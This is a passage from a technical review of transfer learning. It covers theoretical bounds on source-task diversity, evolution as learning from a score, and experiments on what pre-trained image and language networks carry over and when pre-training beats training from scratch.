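Transfer also requires the million source examples. It saves about 16,500 examples per target task, so if source and target examples count equally, it uses less data in total than training each task from scratch only when there are about 61 or more target tasks.

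### Features that no source task uses

The rate above holds only if the source tasks are diverse enough to reveal all $k$ features. Suppose all 100 source tasks in the example put weight on the first nine features and none on the tenth. The learner can then choose any tenth feature and fit the source data equally well. If half of the variation in the target output comes from the true tenth feature, the learner will miss nearly all of that half, even with a billion source examples.

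Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this into a general measure. They compare two errors caused by imperfect features: the average over the source tasks, which training reduces, and the worst over all the new tasks one might meet. If the second is at most $1/\nu$ times the first, the diversity of the source tasks is $\nu$. In the notation used above, the target error then grows at most as

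$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_h + T\,C_f}{n_1T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_f}{n_2}}$$

where $C_h$ is the complexity of the shared features and $C_f$ the complexity of the part that each task adds. This version also covers classification and deep networks whose tasks share every layer but the last. If the source tasks use some feature only weakly, so that $\nu$ drops from 1 to 0.1, the learner needs up to 100 times as much source data to compensate. If they never use it, $\nu$ is zero and no amount is enough.

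Ten features therefore require at least ten source tasks, however many examples each task has, because each task shows the learner only one combination of the features. In 2016, Andreas Maurer and colleagues assumed only that the tasks are drawn at random from a pool, and under that assumption more examples per task can fail to help at all. Du and colleagues got a stronger result by assuming directly that the source tasks cover the features. They also needed the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary.

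The same limit appears for networks that learn from a prompt. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) notes that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, may transfer poorly if it trains on a great many examples from only a few tasks. In the paper's experiments, fairly few tasks were enough for transfer, which worked better when the target task was closer to the source tasks.

Pre-training on text has just one task, predicting the next word, but Du and colleagues remark that the classes in a single classification problem can stand in for separate tasks if they are varied enough. By that reasoning, each word in the vocabulary is a task. Their proof uses a squared error and a linear last layer, so it does not strictly apply to a language model, and nobody can list a language model's "true" features to check whether text covers them. Sutskever's suspicion about emotions still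 fits this framework, because if predicting text hardly ever requires emotions, more text will not supply them.

### Theory of fine-tuning since 2025

In the proofs so far the features stay frozen. Tripuraneni and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, and much of that work is recent.

*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) examines why larger pre-trained models need fewer target examples. It studies methods that leave most of the model unchanged and train a small added part, called an adapter. It proves that a better pre-trained model reduces the number of target examples needed, essentially because a simpler adapter is enough. But as *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) objects, the proof does not show how to pre-train so that the adapter becomes simpler as the data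 grow. This gap matters for the comparison with evolution because it leaves out the outer loop.

Estimates for real language models are consistent with this. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how many bits of extra information a model needs to reach a given score. Olmo3-7B, a pre-trained model with 7 billion weights, needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is roughly 0.6 megabytes, while the weights themselves take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Models with random weights never came close to the same scores. So for this task, nearly all the structure was already in the pre-trained model.

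*LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) splits the error of a fine-tuned transformer into one part from the gap between the pre-training data and the target, and another from fine-tuning on limited data. Only the second part shrinks as the amount of target data grows, much as in the theory of Ben-David and colleagues.

Whether fine-tuning improves the old features or only reweights them depends on details that the older theory ignores. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives exact formulas for a toy network in which each input passes through its own chain of weights. The sizes of the random weights before pre-training determine which of four regimes the network falls into. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let it both reuse and refine its features, which helps most when the target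 task needs only some of them. An inductive bias that a designer sets before pre-training can therefore determine how well the network transfers.

*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) studies Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, on non-linear tasks whose output depends on only $r$ directions in a $d$-dimensional input. The number of pre-training samples grows as a power of $d$, but the number of examples that a new task needs in the prompt grows only as a power of $r$. If the power were 2 in both cases, with $d$ = 1,000 and $r$ = 10, pre-training would take on the order of a million samples and each later task about a hundred examples.

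### Evolution as learning from a score

The theory of evolution as a learning process starts with Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009). He wanted to know which mechanisms can evolve in a realistic time with a realistic population size.

In his model an organism faces $n$ conditions, each either present or absent, and every combination has a best response. One condition might be whether a cell is making a certain protein, and the response might be whether to make another. The organism's circuit scores +1 when it gives the best response and −1 when it does not, and its fitness is its average score. Each generation can try only a moderate number of mutants, and each mutant has only a moderate number of experiences, where "moderate" means growing no faster than a fixed power of $n$. A class of responses is evolvable if, within those limits, selection reliably gets close to the best one from any starting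 point.

Valiant proved that simple "and" rules are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. For example, selection can reach the rule "respond if conditions 1 and 4 are both present" through mutations that each add, drop or swap one condition. With 50 possible conditions, there are about 2,500 mutants to select from at each step.

Parity rules are not evolvable. A parity rule responds if an odd number of the conditions in some chosen set are present. The trouble is already visible with a set of two:

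| Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Correct response | Circuit that follows condition 1 only | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | no | yes | −1 |
| present | absent | yes | yes | +1 |
| absent | present | yes | no | −1 |
| absent | absent | no | no | +1 |

The circuit is half right about which conditions matter, but its fitness is zero, the same as for random responses. Every wrong parity rule of any size also has zero fitness. With 50 conditions there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about 10¹⁵, and selection has nothing to guide it until the right set turns up by chance. Other kinds of circuit don't avoid this problem, because no circuit can score above 0.1 on more than 100 of those rules.

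Parity is easy for a learner that can look at individual cases. Each example gives one equation about which conditions are in the set, so somewhat more than 50 examples, if they contain no errors, are enough to solve for all 50. Parity is hard for evolution because of the signal evolution gets. Vitaly Feldman made this precise in 2008 by proving that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can acquire from correlation queries alone. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and receives only a rough estimate of its correlation with the target, averaged over all cases. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change over time.

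Gradient descent has a similar limitation. When a network trains on squared error over large batches, the target affects the gradient only through its correlations with a set of functions, one per weight, that measure how the output changes with that weight. These are correlation queries too, so parity is hard for gradient descent for much the same reason, although with very small batches the gradient can carry more information about individual examples. The big difference is that one gradient answers as many queries as the network has weights, while one fitness score answers only one.

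Valiant suggests that natural evolution gets around such obstacles by working in stages. The conditions that a circuit takes as input may be the outputs of older circuits. If an environment first rewards the parity of conditions 1 and 2, then adding condition 3 takes one more step among about 50 candidates, and fifty such stages need a few thousand trials instead of 10¹⁵. In this account, evolution is a form of transfer learning, with the stages as source tasks. Networks have learned parity in stages like this in simulations. The process requires each intermediate rule to be useful when it appears, which is a matter of luck because evolution does not aim at the final target.

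### The cost of searching without a gradient

Valiant's theory distinguishes what is possible from what is impossible. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) counts the steps that methods like the evolution strategy worked by hand earlier need on problems with $n$ variables. On average, these methods follow the true gradient of a blurred score, which averages the score over nearby settings of the weights. An evolution strategy is therefore stochastic gradient descent on the blurred score, which is why it can train networks.

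But single moves are very noisy. Nesterov proved that the average squared length of a random estimate can be up to $n + 4$ times that of the true gradient, so the method has to take steps about $n$ times smaller. It needs at most about $n$ times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent. The later journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, gives the same bound.

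One might expect each gradient to cost $n$ times as much as a score, which would even things out. It does not. Nesterov recalls a result from the early 1980s that a program can compute all $n$ slopes for at most about four times the work of computing the function once. A random step needs two scores. For a million weights, the gradient-free method could then take up to

$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000$$

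times as much computation, and for a network the size of GPT-3 the factor would be close to 90 billion.

These are upper limits that Nesterov proved for convex functions, which have a single valley, while the scores of neural networks have many. The limit also counts variables that may not matter. If the score depends on only $r$ directions among the $n$, noise in the other directions doesn't change it, and the factor is about $r$. This could be why random search can work close to the weights of a large pre-trained model, where only a few directions may still need adjusting.

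One cause of the gap in computation between evolution and pre-training, estimated above at 14 orders of magnitude, is therefore that a score carries far less information than a gradient. This supports the claim that pre-training needs less computation, but only where a gradient exists. Nesterov lists cases where it does not exist or is impractical to compute, such as old software that returns only a value, or too little memory to store the intermediate results that fast gradient computation needs. Choosing a network's wiring is another such case, and there evolutionary search competes with other methods that also have no gradient to use.

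The theorems are less useful for judging whether evolution finds structure that pre-training misses. Valiant's model fixes the best response to every situation before the search begins, and even the drifting version has a target at every moment. Du and colleagues assume that the source and target tasks already share their features. Natural evolution had no preset list of tasks. When plants spread over land, they created leaves to eat, and with them problems that no animal had faced before. No bound here includes a term for a search that changes its own problems, so evidence on that has to come from simulations.

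## Experiments on what pre-trained networks carry over

The theory of transfer assumes that source and target tasks share features. To test what a real network passes on, researchers copy only some of its layers, shuffle its weights while keeping their sizes, or delete part of the trained model, then measure how much performance on the target task drops. Early experiments used image networks. Later researchers asked similar questions about language models, mainly whether the useful part consists of stored facts or procedures for solving problems.

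### Copying layers one at a time

In nearly every network trained on photographs, the first layer learns to detect edges and blobs of colour. The last layer has one unit for each class in the source task, so it is useless for other classes. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how well the layers in between transfer to another task.

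Yosinski et al. (2014) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for B.

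As a control, they copied layers from the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Even though the task was the same, accuracy dropped when the cut came after layers 3 to 6, and most of all after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that retraining the upper layers could not recover while the lower ones stayed fixed. Without this control, the middle layers would have looked more specialised than they are.

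Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. At layers 3 to 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from separating layers that depended on each other. At layers 6 and 7, most of it came from features that suited A's classes and not B's. The drop also grew with the distance between the tasks. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 8 points when the classes were split at random, but by 25 points when one half held man-made things and the other natural ones. Even features from a distant task worked better than frozen random ones, which left the network near chance when they filled three or more layers.

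When the copied layers could keep learning, the losses in accuracy disappeared. The fine-tuned networks beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training does not explain this, because the B-to-B controls trained for as long and gained almost nothing. The effect of training on A was still present after 450,000 further training steps.

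### The size of the weights

A network trains more slowly if its starting weights are too large or too small. Pre-trained weights already have a suitable size, whatever features they encode, so some of the benefit of pre-training might come from the size of the weights rather than the features.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet pre-training on medical images, including about 250,000 photographs of the retina. It barely changed the final scores but made training much faster. To find out why, they measured the mean and variance of the pre-trained weights in each layer, then replaced them with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. This destroyed every pre-trained feature but still sped up training a good deal.

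Random starting weights of the same scale as the pre-trained ones also improved accuracy when data were scarce. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached an AUC of 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% from random weights of the matching scale, and 94.8% from the full pre-trained weights (guessing gives 50%). The scale of the weights therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain from pre-training.

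Raghu and colleagues also copied the pre-trained layers in stages. Copying the first layer sped up training the most, and edge detectors written from a mathematical formula worked just as well in its place, so a network can get this part of the structure without pre-training on a million photographs. The first layer did less for accuracy. With 5,000 images, copying it raised the score from 92.2% to 92.9%, while copying every layer raised it to 94.6%.

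*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison with more networks and datasets, and found that the earlier result held only for some of them. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and tissue slides, the gains were again small and came mostly from the size of the weights. But DeiT, a transformer for images, gained a lot on the same data, and all of its gain came from the pre-trained weights themselves. One likely reason is that a network like ResNet-50 is built to treat nearby pixels as related, whereas a transformer has to learn this. On skin images, which look most like ImageNet photographs, every network reused features.

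### Scrambled images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, left the network intact and instead cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks still contain recognisable parts of objects. One-pixel blocks preserve only the image's colours, so detectors for edges or fur are of no use.

For photographs and clip art, the accuracy gained from pre-training shrank as the shuffled image blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the gain came from reusing features. For crude line drawings the gain did not shrink, so something else in the weights was helping. Networks that started from random weights learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, while pre-trained ones kept roughly the same speed. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this difference in speed to low-level statistics, such as the overall distribution of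 pixel values, which shuffling does not change.

They also fine-tuned from copies of the network saved at different points in pre-training. The gain in fine-tuning speed levelled off after about 10 rounds through the source data, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about round 60. A short pre-training run can therefore make later learning fast without supplying most of the features that improve the final result.

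### Where fine-tuned networks end up

Averaging the weights of two networks with the same design usually gives a bad network, even if both do the task well, because their features are arranged differently. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged pairs of networks fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. These averages performed well, and some did slightly better than either network in the pair. Averages of two networks trained from scratch performed poorly, even when both had started from identical random weights.

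The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes and computed similar features. On a standard measure of feature similarity that runs from 0 to 1, the first block of layers scored 0.82 for two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays and 0.01 for two trained on them from scratch. The source task therefore shortens training and also largely determines which of many possible solutions the network reaches. This is relevant to evolutionary searches that start from a pre-trained model, because they depend on finding good solutions close to it.

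Similarity alone does not show that the pre-trained features are useful. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of large networks change little during training even when they start from random weights, because the network has more capacity than the task needs.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, fine-tuned models were less accurate than linear probes on inputs that differed somewhat from the target examples, averaging 59.3% against 66.2% over ten test sets. For example, after learning to classify sketches, fine-tuned models scored 55.5% on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things, while the probes scored 79.7%. A network that keeps its features through fine-tuning should still work on such inputs, so fine-tuning seems to have lost some of those features.

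For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pre-training has already found the ideal feature, $z = x_1 + x_2$. Only the final weight $v$, which should be 2, remains to be learned. Suppose also that $x_2$ is zero in every target example.

A probe leaves the feature alone and learns $v = 2$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning that starts from $v = 0$ and takes small steps changes both $v$ and the feature's weight on $x_1$, since raising either one lowers the error. It stops when their product reaches 2, with $v$ at about 1.25 and the weight on $x_1$ at about 1.60. The feature's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, because no example gave any reason to change it. The network now computes

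$$2x_1 + 1.25x_2$$

This fits the target examples perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. The paper calls this feature distortion and proves it occurs in two-layer linear networks even when the pre-trained features are perfect.

The remedy is to train a probe first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, $v$ is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error and the parameters don't change. In the real experiments, this procedure averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, beating both other methods on both measures. It took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On one set of animal photographs, the features moved roughly a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

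Fine-tuning sometimes does better than a probe on shifted data. With a weaker pre-trained model on the animal photographs, fine-tuning scored 71% and the probe 66%, because the features needed changing. Fine-tuning also did better when the new test data were almost the same as the old.

### Procedures and facts in language models

Karpathy claims that pre-training teaches both facts and procedures, which raises the question of which training documents matter for each. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using influence functions, which estimate how much more or less likely an answer would become if one document had counted slightly more in training. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million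 training documents by their influence on each model's answers.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation instead. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, documents giving the method in code or as a formula were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

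A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. In contrast, a document's influence on one factual question mostly did not predict its influence on another. This is good evidence of transfer within a type of problem. But the documents that influenced one type of mathematics mostly differed from those that influenced another, so the study did not find a general procedure for reasoning.

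The ranking also covered only a sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the sample contained worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, yet those documents did not rank highly.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested the distinction by editing a model. They estimated how much its average error over a large sample of text would rise if the weights shifted slightly in each possible direction. Directions that many inputs use score highly, while a direction that serves a single memorised passage scores low because it hardly affects the average. They removed the low-scoring directions from three late layers of OLMo-2, an openly documented model with 7 billion weights.

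The edited model could complete only 3.4% of the training passages it had previously recited. It kept 95–106% of its scores on logic tests, 93–99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, and 74–86% on questions that required facts from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

The edit harmed arithmetic more than recall of facts, and the model kept only 66–74% of its original scores on mathematics tests. On one school problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This complicates a simple division between facts and procedures, because choosing the steps seems to use widely shared structure, while doing the sums may rely on something closer to a memorised table. Merullo and colleagues could not tell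 whether the model had memorised the sums or needed very precise, rarely used directions to calculate them. Ruis and colleagues scored each worked answer as a whole, so their method would not separate choosing the steps from doing the sums.

### Whether facts and reasoning occupy different layers

Several studies looked for a split between recall and reasoning across a model's layers. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the same models answering quickly and reasoning slowly. Their lower layers behaved alike in both modes, but their higher layers differed. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) disabled the parts of models that it had linked to recall. Factual precision fell by up to 15%, while reasoning stayed intact. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning caused a similar drop in reasoning.

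*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025), the study most relevant to transfer, fine-tuned a small model on deliberately wrong arithmetic rules and then tested whether it applied them in word problems. With many of its deep layers frozen, the model still learned the rules but failed to apply them in the word problems, and the gap between the tests of the rules themselves and the word problems reached 80%. Freezing the early layers made a difference of no more than 15%.

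This is the opposite of the result for image networks, where the late layers were the least useful to copy. A language model's late layers seem to be useful for many tasks. One reason may be that predicting text, unlike sorting photographs into 500 classes, already involves many kinds of task.

The evidence for a division by depth is weaker than it looks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing middle or deep layers made scores on school mathematics problems collapse. But a long calculation can fail at any step, so it may be more sensitive to damage than recalling a single fact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both. They also warn that when a linear probe fails to find an answer in a layer, the information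 may still be there in a form the probe cannot read.

### Pre-training on data that contain no facts

Pre-training on data without any facts separates procedures from facts more directly. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, generated sequences with simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, and trained language models on these before giving them ordinary text. After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, equal to about 0.3% of the usual amount of text, a model reached the same prediction error on web text with 55% of that usual amount. The warm-up still helped models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

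When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, most of the benefit of the warm-up disappeared. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights, so their sizes do not explain the benefit. When they shuffled the generated sequences, which keeps the symbols but removes their order, performance fell to that of a model with no warm-up.

They also found that copying part of a network can work better than copying all of it. A transformer alternates attention layers, which select the earlier tokens to draw on, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table gives the accuracy of small two-layer models, some of which were first trained to remove duplicates from lists. In the last row, the feed-forward layers come from a model trained to predict a cellular automaton, a simple rule that updates a line of cells.

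| What the model started with | Looking up a value in a list | Adding numbers written backwards | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.3% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| All layers from the duplicates model | 18.9% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Its attention layers only | 88.9% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Its attention layers and the automaton model's feed-forward layers | 94.4% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

Copying from the duplicates model alone caused negative transfer on addition with both kinds of copying. The combined model did well on every task, so engineers could combine useful parts from separate source tasks, at least in networks this small.

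Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested how specific the benefit is. They first trained models of 135 million and 360 million weights to simulate a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The models had to work out what remained after a series of additions and removals. This warm-up took about 1% of the training tokens, and the models then trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text.

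The warm-up on the stack task did not make the models better at predicting text. But after fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 3.9 points higher on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four linked steps. The gains were limited to questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent improvement on questions that compare separate facts. The benefit vanished when the experimenters replaced the stack with a queue, where the first item in is the first out. Mixing the stack task into the ordinary text was much less effective than doing it first, and doing it afterwards did not help.

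A few lines of code can generate the warm-up data, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short formula might one day produce the resulting starting weights directly. A starting network that can be specified so briefly has more in common with a genome than a store of facts does. But the network still has to learn mostly from ordinary text, and people chose the algorithms. The failure of the queue task suggests that choosing a good one is not easy.

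### What taking a network apart cannot show

If damaging part of a network removes a skill, the skill relies on that part but may not be stored there, because other parts may depend on its output. Copying experiments can only show that a feature is general relative to particular tasks. Yosinski and colleagues defined generality by how well features learned on one task work on another, so a different target task could give a different answer.

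The table describes what pre-trained networks pass on, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether pre-training is the best way to find this structure. They directly compare pre-training with another source only for edge detectors, which can be built from a formula and are the easiest part to replace.

| What carries over | How well it transfers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level features | Very well between kinds of photograph; formulas can replace some of them | Yosinski and colleagues copied layers; Raghu and colleagues substituted synthetic edge detectors |
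| Weight scale | Speeds up training on many image tasks; does not explain gains from procedural data | Raghu and colleagues kept only the mean and variance; Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights |
| Procedures | Well within a type of problem, less reliably between types; arithmetic is fragile | Ruis and colleagues traced influential documents; Shinnick and colleagues compared warm-up tasks |
| Facts | Useful where a task needs the same fact; rare facts are easily lost | Merullo and colleagues removed rarely used weight directions |
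| Task-specific layers | Poorly when frozen, and worse for distant tasks; fine-tuning repairs much of the loss | Yosinski and colleagues found losses of 8 points for similar tasks and 25 for dissimilar ones |

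## Experiments on when pre-training beats training from scratch

An engineer with a new task needs to know whether a pre-trained network will give a better result than random starting weights. The standard experiment trains the same network twice on the same target data, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones, and compares the two trained networks on test data. The answer depends heavily on the amount of target data and the length of training.

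### Classifying photographs

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 image networks both from scratch and from ImageNet weights on 12 sets of photographs, which ranged from about 2,000 training images of flowers to about 76,000 of food. Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset. It was also faster. One network needed an average of 1,151 training steps to come close to its best accuracy after pre-training, but 19,531 from scratch.

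Pre-training barely improved accuracy on two tasks. The best network identified cars by make, model and year with 93.3% accuracy after pre-training and 92.7% from scratch. For types of aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. Both training sets have fewer than 10,000 images, so plentiful target data can't explain the small gains. ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than the car set does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into ten broad types, whereas the target task has 196 classes. The source task therefore provided little training in telling similar saloons apart. Pre-training helped more on the pets set, where most of the cat and dog breeds are ImageNet classes. This fits the theory that transfer cannot supply features that no source task uses. On aircraft, training from scratch had already caught up with pre-training at 16 photographs of each type, or 1,600 in all.

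### Training for long enough

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. By 2018 most engineers assumed that a good detector had to start from ImageNet weights. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested this assumption on COCO, which has 118,000 labelled training photographs. The experiments changed the number of training steps for a standard detector. They also changed how the network rescales its internal values, because the usual method works badly with the small batches that detectors train on.

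After 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the detector trained from scratch scored 36.8 and the pre-trained one 40.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1, respectively. Stopping at 180,000 steps would have made pre-training look 3.5 points better, when it had only given the detector a head start.

The detector trained from scratch and the pre-trained one gave similar results after similar amounts of training, measured in pixels. The one trained from scratch got three times as many steps on COCO, but the pre-trained one had already been through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs about a hundred times. COCO photographs are much larger, and each detector processed about 9 trillion pixels in total, including pre-training.

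He and colleagues then reduced the target data:

| COCO training photographs | Score with pre-training | Score from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

The training settings for the smaller sets were chosen to suit the pre-trained detector and reused for training from scratch, which favours pre-training. But tuning the settings for training from scratch at 1,000 photographs raised the score only to 5.4. Pre-training therefore goes from convenient to necessary somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 photographs, as the training set shrinks.

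Results on a second set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, seem to contradict this. PASCAL VOC has 15,000 training images, but the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pre-trained one, even after eight times as many steps. He and colleagues suspect the reason is that these photographs contain fewer objects, about 2.3 each compared with 7 in COCO. That makes roughly 35,000 labelled objects, between the 25,000 in the COCO subset where training from scratch failed and the 70,000 in the one where it succeeded.

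Detectors trained from scratch scored about a point higher than pre-trained ones on a stricter measure that counts a box only if it fits the object tightly. ImageNet labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, so pre-training on them does little to help a detector place boxes.

Labelled examples are still scarce in medical imaging, and results there resemble the bottom rows of the table. In *nnFoundation* (2026), which covers three-dimensional scans, pre-trained models did much better than models trained from scratch when there was little target data. One pre-trained model for outlining organs and tumours kept about 99% of its full performance with 15% of the usual fine-tuning computation, and still beat models trained from scratch for the full time. Pre-training also helped on scans that differed from the target training data, where it raised the overlap between predicted and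 true outlines from 70.4 to 74.9 out of 100.

### The gain measured in target data

A two-point gain in classifying aircraft is not comparable to a two-point gain in object detection. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures the benefit of pre-training as "effective data transferred". This is how much more target data a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the pre-trained network's performance.

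In one example, a transformer with 40 million weights is pre-trained on English text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python code. A transformer of the same size trained only on Python needs about 300 million characters, roughly 1,000 times as much Python, to predict code equally well.

They repeated this for many sizes of network and dataset, and found that the results roughly follow

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times D_F^{\,0.18} \times N^{\,0.38}$$

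where $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters) and $N$ is the number of weights. For the example this gives about 140 million characters, half of what the curves show, so it's only a rough guide. The exponents are the useful part. Ten times as much Python makes pre-training worth only 1.5 times as many characters, so the multiplier falls from about 470 to about 70. Ten times as many weights makes it worth 2.4 times as many characters, which is why large networks gain more from pre-training when target data are scarce.

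How close the source task is to the target task also matters. When half of the pre-training data was code in languages other than Python, the exponent on fine-tuning data fell to 0.096 and the constant in front rose to 210,000. For the same example, the formula then gives about 550 million characters, four times as many as with English text alone.

By this measure, 24 billion characters of pre-training text replaced 300 million characters of Python, a ratio of about 80 to 1. If text were as hard to get as Python, pre-training would not be worthwhile for one task, but text is far more plentiful.

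Effective data can also be negative. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest networks, with about one million weights, did better from scratch than after pre-training. The pre-trained ones didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a network of that size can use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pre-training had hardened the weights. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and doing so might have removed some of the effect. They also studied only one target task and could not say whether large networks would behave the same way.

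The later paper *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates a "transfer gap", the most that pre-training could contribute to a target task even with unlimited source data. An engineer can use this estimate to decide when to stop adding source data and collect target data instead. For image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that more pre-training data usually helps more than a larger model or more fine-tuning data. He and colleagues gave almost the opposite advice for detection, recommending collecting target data, but their source and target tasks matched poorly and COCO was already large.

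### Whether a better source model transfers better

If pre-training supplies general features, a network that does better on the source task should also do better on the target task. Across 16 networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average target accuracy was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 for fine-tuning.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the target task was still 0.55 for networks trained from scratch, and 0.86 on the larger target datasets. So part of what transfers is the network's design, an inductive bias that can be reused without pre-training.

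A network can also do well on the source task and still have features that transfer poorly. Four common training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but together they changed the accuracy of linear probes on the target tasks by about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 target datasets in the earlier study came from the web, like ImageNet. They chose six datasets collected by experts for practical purposes, such as monitoring wildlife with automatic cameras and detecting eye disease, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each. Among networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, ten extra points on ImageNet were associated with about three extra points on images of proteins in cells,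 one on wildlife photographs, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

The tasks still had room for improvement. On the eye images, the winner of a public competition scored 0.936, while Fang and colleagues' best entry scored 0.896, even with more varied training images and other improvements. Their study shows that a better score on the source task is weak evidence of a better score on the target task when the target images don't resemble the source images. It does not show that pre-training was useless on these tasks, because it compares pre-trained networks with one another.

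### Pre-training for too long

Contrary to He and colleagues' advice, language models have been pre-trained for longer and longer. A common rule from 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many as the rule recommends. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune.

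Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights whose developers had published copies from many points in its pre-training. They fine-tuned the copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on some general tests. It did no better than the copy trained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only 2–3%. They did not see it in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

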